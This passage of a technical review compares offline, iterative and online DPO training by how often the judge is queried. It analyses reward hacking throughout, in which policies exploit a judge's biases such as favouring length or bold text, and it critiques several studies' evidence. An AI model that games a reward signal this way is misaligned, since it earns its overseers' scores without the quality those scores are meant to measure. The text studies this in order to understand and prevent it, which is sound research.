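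Two studies have each done part of this experiment. In the preference-distillation study by Zhang and colleagues, the gold reward model that had supplied the labels also scored the trained policy. It scored the DPO policy's outputs higher than the starting model's 78.6% of the time, and the average score rose by 1.22, so drift away from the labeller's standard did not dominate in that run. But the labeller was the only evaluator, so the study could not show whether the outputs deserved their higher scores. Rafailov and colleagues used an independent evaluator but had no new scores from the labellers. Their declining runs would be the most interesting ones to score again with the original judge, because copied bias, extended bias and drift predict different results there.

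A DPO run on random labels would be a useful baseline. Since DPO can memorise random labels, this run can also move a policy far from the reference model, but in a direction unrelated to any judge's preferences. One would compare this policy with the ordinary one at the same KL divergence from the reference model and measure how far judge A overrates the outputs of each, counting only outputs with more of the feature than any labelled response had. If A's errors are no larger for the ordinary policy, its extrapolation finds the judge's errors no more often than any other movement would. If they are clearly larger, the judge and the policy tend to extend the same preferences in the same direction, and a judge could overrate the outputs of a policy trained offline even when they are unlike any it had labelled.

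## Training that returns to the judge in rounds

Some methods alternate between labelling and training, which puts them between using a fixed set of labels and having a judge score every new batch. In these methods, the judge scores the results of DPO's extrapolation one round late, because responses that training has made common appear among the next samples.

### One loss, different access to the judge

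Iterative DPO repeats the offline procedure in rounds. In each round, a frozen copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several responses to each prompt. The judge scores them, the developer pairs the best response to each prompt with the worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. The developer then copies the policy's new parameters into the generator and starts the next round.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range from offline to online DPO with one number, the *synchronisation interval* $s$, which counts the updates between each copying of the trained weights into the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never copies them, so $s = \infty$, while fully online DPO copies them after every update, so $s = 1$. They call everything in between semi-online. The settings differ only in the age of the model that writes the responses. They all use the same DPO loss, and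 the judge can score the same number of responses in each.

A verdict can influence which responses the judge evaluates next only when the generator changes, so the search can adapt only once per round. Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,500 updates in their instruction-following runs, which allows 1,500 rounds at $s = 1$, 300 at $s = 5$ and 150 at $s = 10$. Iterative recipes often have about three. By this count, semi-online training is much closer to the online end.

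A new round may also bring a new reference model. Suppose that every round trains to the optimum against the same judge. If the reference model stays fixed, further rounds change nothing, because the optimum stays where it was. If each round instead takes the latest policy as its reference, each one multiplies in another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

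This is the optimum of a single run with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$. In the earlier example, where a response is overrated by 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor grows from 7.4 after one round to about 400 after three.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, find the same behaviour in a simplified model where each response is a single number and the judge prefers numbers close to a target. If the starting policy has variance $\sigma^2$, the distance from its average to the target after $t$ rounds is $\beta/(\beta + 2t\sigma^2)$ times the original distance. They assume the judge's target is correct. If it were wrong, the policy would also converge to it.

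Updating the reference model can also keep training stable. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it for mathematics and kept it fixed for instruction following. In mathematics runs where they kept it fixed instead, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers. They call this reward hacking in one caption, but the checker's scores on validation problems fell along with answer length, so the policy gained nothing from a judge error.

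### How a favoured feature grows between rounds

Suppose the starting policy's responses contain one bold phrase on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events do. The judge prefers responses with more bold phrases, and each round of training doubles a response's weight for every bold phrase it contains. The average then doubles every round. The table compares one round of 300,000 responses with three rounds of 100,000 each.

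| Responses that the judge scores | Average number of bold phrases | Responses with eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: 300,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 1: 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2: 100,000 | 2 | 110 |
| Round 3: 100,000 | 4 | 5,100 |

The judge gives the same number of verdicts whether training is offline or in rounds, but the offline data contains almost no heavily formatted responses. By the third round, such responses are common enough for the judge's ratings of them to affect training.

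The effect of the next round depends on how the judge labels the new pairs. Both judges in the earlier example prefer three headings to two, but only the first keeps adding points for headings beyond three. If the policy has moved to ten headings after the first round, the two judges will disagree on the pairs it writes. The first judge's labels favor even more headings, so they now support a bias that DPO had only extended beyond the earlier labels. The second judge's labels push the policy back toward fewer headings.

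Zhang and colleagues' experiments with planted formatting bias fit the first case, since three rounds of DPO produced far more bold text than one round over the same number of prompts. Bold text is a simple feature, though, and the number of rounds should matter more for exploits with several parts. If the judge rewards each part only when the previous ones are present, and each part is rare, training needs roughly one round per part. Three rounds could then find a three-part exploit but would be unlikely to find a ten-part one, while 150 rounds could find either.

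### Results at different synchronisation intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a rule-based program, Math-Verify, checked the final answers. For everyday requests, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on the MATH-500 problems for the training on mathematics, and results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests for the training on everyday requests.

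| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online, $s = 5$ | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Most of the gain comes from returning to the judge at all. In mathematics, copying every 100 updates did as well as copying after every update. On open-ended requests, the Arena-Hard score still rose when $s$ dropped from 10 to 5, but AlpacaEval 2 showed no such trend.

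Responses also grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's bias toward length, and they selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted score to compensate. Online training on everyday requests lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A policy that had reached 58.7% through mathematical training fell to 33.3% after further training against the reward model. The policies may have exploited the reward model's errors, or they may have lost skills that the new task did not exercise. Lanchantin and colleagues report this test only for fully online runs, so it does not show whether more rounds lowered accuracy further.

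In the iterative and online runs on mathematics, the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell sharply. This probably limits later rounds, because a less varied policy produces fewer new kinds of response for the judge to evaluate. Early rounds may therefore account for more than a proportional share of the search.

### Whether a few rounds are safer than many

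Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that fully online training is vulnerable to reward hacking, and that repeating offline training fewer than ten times is "much less likely" to lead to it. Their experiments support the claim about fully online training.

The gold evaluator was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model that also labelled the training pairs. The judge was this same model in some online runs and a smaller reward model trained on the labelled pairs in others. The online runs below used a loss related to DPO that also accounts for the size of the judge's score differences. Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the gold evaluator preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

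| Training | Source of the verdicts | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one round | Gold evaluator | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online | Gold evaluator | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Offline training, three rounds | Gold evaluator | 83.0% | 90.3% |

Policies trained against the learned reward model showed the familiar pattern of a rising judge's score and a falling gold score. They did much worse than policies that trained directly on the gold evaluator's labels and never sampled a new response.

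The second half of the claim remains untested. The gold evaluator supplied the labels in every iterative run, and the experiment defines quality by that same evaluator, so there was no judge error to exploit, however many rounds the policy trained for. A fair test would run three rounds against the learned reward model and compare the result with online training against the same model.

The last row even gives some reason to doubt the claim. The 70-billion-parameter policy scored 90.3% after three offline rounds and 90.1% after three rounds of online training, so a few rounds can raise a judge's score about as much as continuous access. If a judge overrates something that already appears in the first samples, three rounds may be enough to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues' policy used bold slightly more often after three rounds of DPO than another policy did after PPO. The claim is more plausible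 for exploits that take many steps to assemble.

Kim and colleagues looked for reward hacking after two rounds and reported no sign of it. They began with an 8-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback pairs. In each round, the latest policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork scored them. The highest-scoring response replaced the existing preferred response if it scored higher than that one. They then tested the policies on four benchmarks.

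| Policy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| After the first round | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| After the second round | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

Skywork scored the second-round policy's responses higher than those of the policy trained on the original pairs on 58.6% of prompts. Yet the second-round policy scored lower on all four benchmarks, and its instruction following fell by 7.6 points. Exploitation would be expected to raise the judge score while performance elsewhere falls, so "no sign" of it is too strong. However, the benchmarks do not measure the quality of the responses that Skywork scored, and a general loss of skill would look the same. An independent evaluator of those responses could have shown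 which explanation was right.

### Mistakes that fresh labels correct

New labels can also undo harm that an earlier round caused. Kim and colleagues describe how a single gradient step changes a response's probability, ignoring parameters that responses share. The probability rises if the response wins its comparisons more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts, falls if it wins less often, and does not change if the response appears in no pair.

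The 92% policy from the three-response example mostly writes the unlabelled response c. If it writes five responses per prompt in a second round, about a third of the prompts yield at least one response other than c, nearly always a. Suppose the judge prefers a to c in 90% of these comparisons. If the reference model is reset to the current policy, every implicit reward starts at zero, so the predicted chance of c winning is 50%. Because c actually wins only 10% of the time, training makes it rarer.

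A second round could likewise correct the safety-trained models that had drifted from refusing to complying, because their compliant answers would now be among the samples and would lose the judge's comparisons. But this corrects only the mistakes that the judge penalises. If the judge overrates c and prefers it 90% of the time, the same rule makes c even more common.

The recipe also has to allow the policy's new mistakes to become rejected responses. Kim and colleagues' procedure replaced preferred responses with better-scoring ones but kept the original rejected responses. A poor response from the latest policy could be left out of the preferred examples, but it never became a rejected one.

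Lanchantin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of correction. In online and semi-online training on mathematics, they added a term that rewards the policy for writing the preferred responses, which is one of the repairs for offline DPO, and saw no benefit. They explain that the preferred responses had not lost much probability, as one would expect if new pairs kept correcting the drift. They did not test the term in offline training for comparison.

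*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a theoretical and experimental study of online training, questions whether interaction helps language models for the same reason it helps in robotics and other fields, where a learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes. A language model usually cannot delete a token once it has written it, so it has less opportunity to recover within a response. Correction between rounds does not require recovery, since the policy only has to learn not to write the mistake.

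### New samples, old labels

The judge used in each round is often a reward model fitted once to the original labels. The labellers then don't judge the new responses, and everything the policy learns comes from pairs it could have trained on directly. Yet training this way tends to work better than offline DPO. Tang and colleagues investigated this gap with controlled experiments in 2024, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* lists their study among several comparisons in which online methods performed better.

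The result is puzzling because *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, in an idealised setting, the two approaches have the same solutions, whatever responses the dataset covers. The theorem assumes that both procedures reach their exact optimum, that the reward models can express the same score functions as the policies (a policy's score for a response is its log-probability), and that training rewards entropy instead of penalising divergence from a reference model. A second version allows a reference model, but requires the set of available policies to contain the best fits among all possible policies.

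The idea behind the proof is short. If a reward model's score is the log-probability of some policy, then the policy that best balances that score against entropy is

$$\frac{\exp(\log \pi(y \mid x))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\log \pi(y' \mid x))} = \pi(y \mid x),$$

so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting would have found.

The accompanying experiments closely matched these conditions. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in both the offline and online runs. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same preference data. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones.

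| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO gained about six points without any new human labels and took no more gradient steps than offline DPO from the same starting model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A few labels may be enough to learn a simple scoring rule, and online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for some such rule, whereas offline DPO has to use the same labels to search among all policies.

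If this is right, the gain comes from the reward model's scores for unlabelled responses, which is also where its dangerous errors lie. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the same arrangement produced worse policies than offline DPO. Their prompts came from general conversations with chatbots, where a reward model may well generalise less reliably than on summaries of Reddit posts. The two studies also used different models and losses, so the range of prompts is only one possible explanation.

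### When the policy labels its own responses

A developer can dispense with the reward model too and let DPO's implicit reward choose the new pairs. After the first round, the implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_1$ the trained policy. Suppose that the second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference model and reaches the optimum for this reward. The result is

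$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second round repeats whatever change the first one made, whether that change was supported by the labels or was a side effect of the loss. In the three-response example, a round of self-labelling moves c's share from 20% to 11% in one policy and from 92% to 99.6% in the other, although no one has expressed an opinion on c.

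Here, then, training does search the implicit reward for errors, unlike in ordinary DPO, because the reward stays fixed while the reference model moves.

Self-labelled rounds query the learned implicit reward adaptively, but they don't query the original judge again. Two judges that agree on the first round's labels therefore lead to the same implicit reward, and to the same policy after any number of self-labelled rounds. The lack of new judge queries may be why such rounds helped Lin and colleagues' policy much less than rounds in which an explicit reward model chose the pairs.

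Kim and colleagues also mention methods in which the language model ranks its own responses while it trains. Such a judge retains information from earlier training that the preference labels do not contain, so it can sometimes correct a mistake. But it may change along with the policy and start to share the policy's errors.

### Offline training followed by online training

Many developers run offline DPO before online training, so the offline phase determines how often the policy writes each kind of exploit when the online search begins.

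Suppose that an exploit makes up 0.1% of outputs and that the offline labels favour it 60% of the time. At the optimum, DPO multiplies its odds by 58 if $\beta = 0.1$ and by 1.5 if $\beta = 1$. In the earlier growth example, which had no offline phase, such an exploit took 99 online steps to reach half of all outputs. After DPO, it would take 41 steps if $\beta = 0.1$ and 93 if $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ makes the offline phase more conservative and should therefore delay exploitation, if the online judge has the same bias as the labels.

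Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each resulting policy online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They used the accuracy of the final answers as the gold evaluator. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$ to 43.0 at 1.0 and 145.8 at 2.38.

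They describe this as a perfect rank correlation with $p < 0.05$. But three values can be ordered in only six ways, so the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. A rank correlation across three single runs therefore cannot reach significance, and they report no repeated runs.

The measure of damage is also unreliable. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the judge's score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second ratio from the first, and add up only the positive differences. A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference falls to about −3 million, which matches an accuracy of 36% if the starting accuracy was zero. After such a start, any correct answer makes the difference hugely negative, so it is left out of the sum. This run may therefore show the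 least damage only because the model got no answers right in its first evaluation. The differences were mostly negative in all three runs, which by this definition means that accuracy had grown faster than the judge's score.

Their proposed mechanism has little support either. They suggest that a large $\beta$ makes the policy less varied, which leads it to responses on which the reward models disagree. Disagreement increased with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But before online training, all three policies had an entropy between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during training. Their derivation also concludes that entropy rises with $\beta$, the reverse of what they set out to prove.

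Finally, the strength of the online penalty also depended on $\beta$, so the runs differed in both phases. A better test would keep the online phase identical, repeat each run several times, and count, before that phase starts, how often each policy produces the responses that the reward models overrate.
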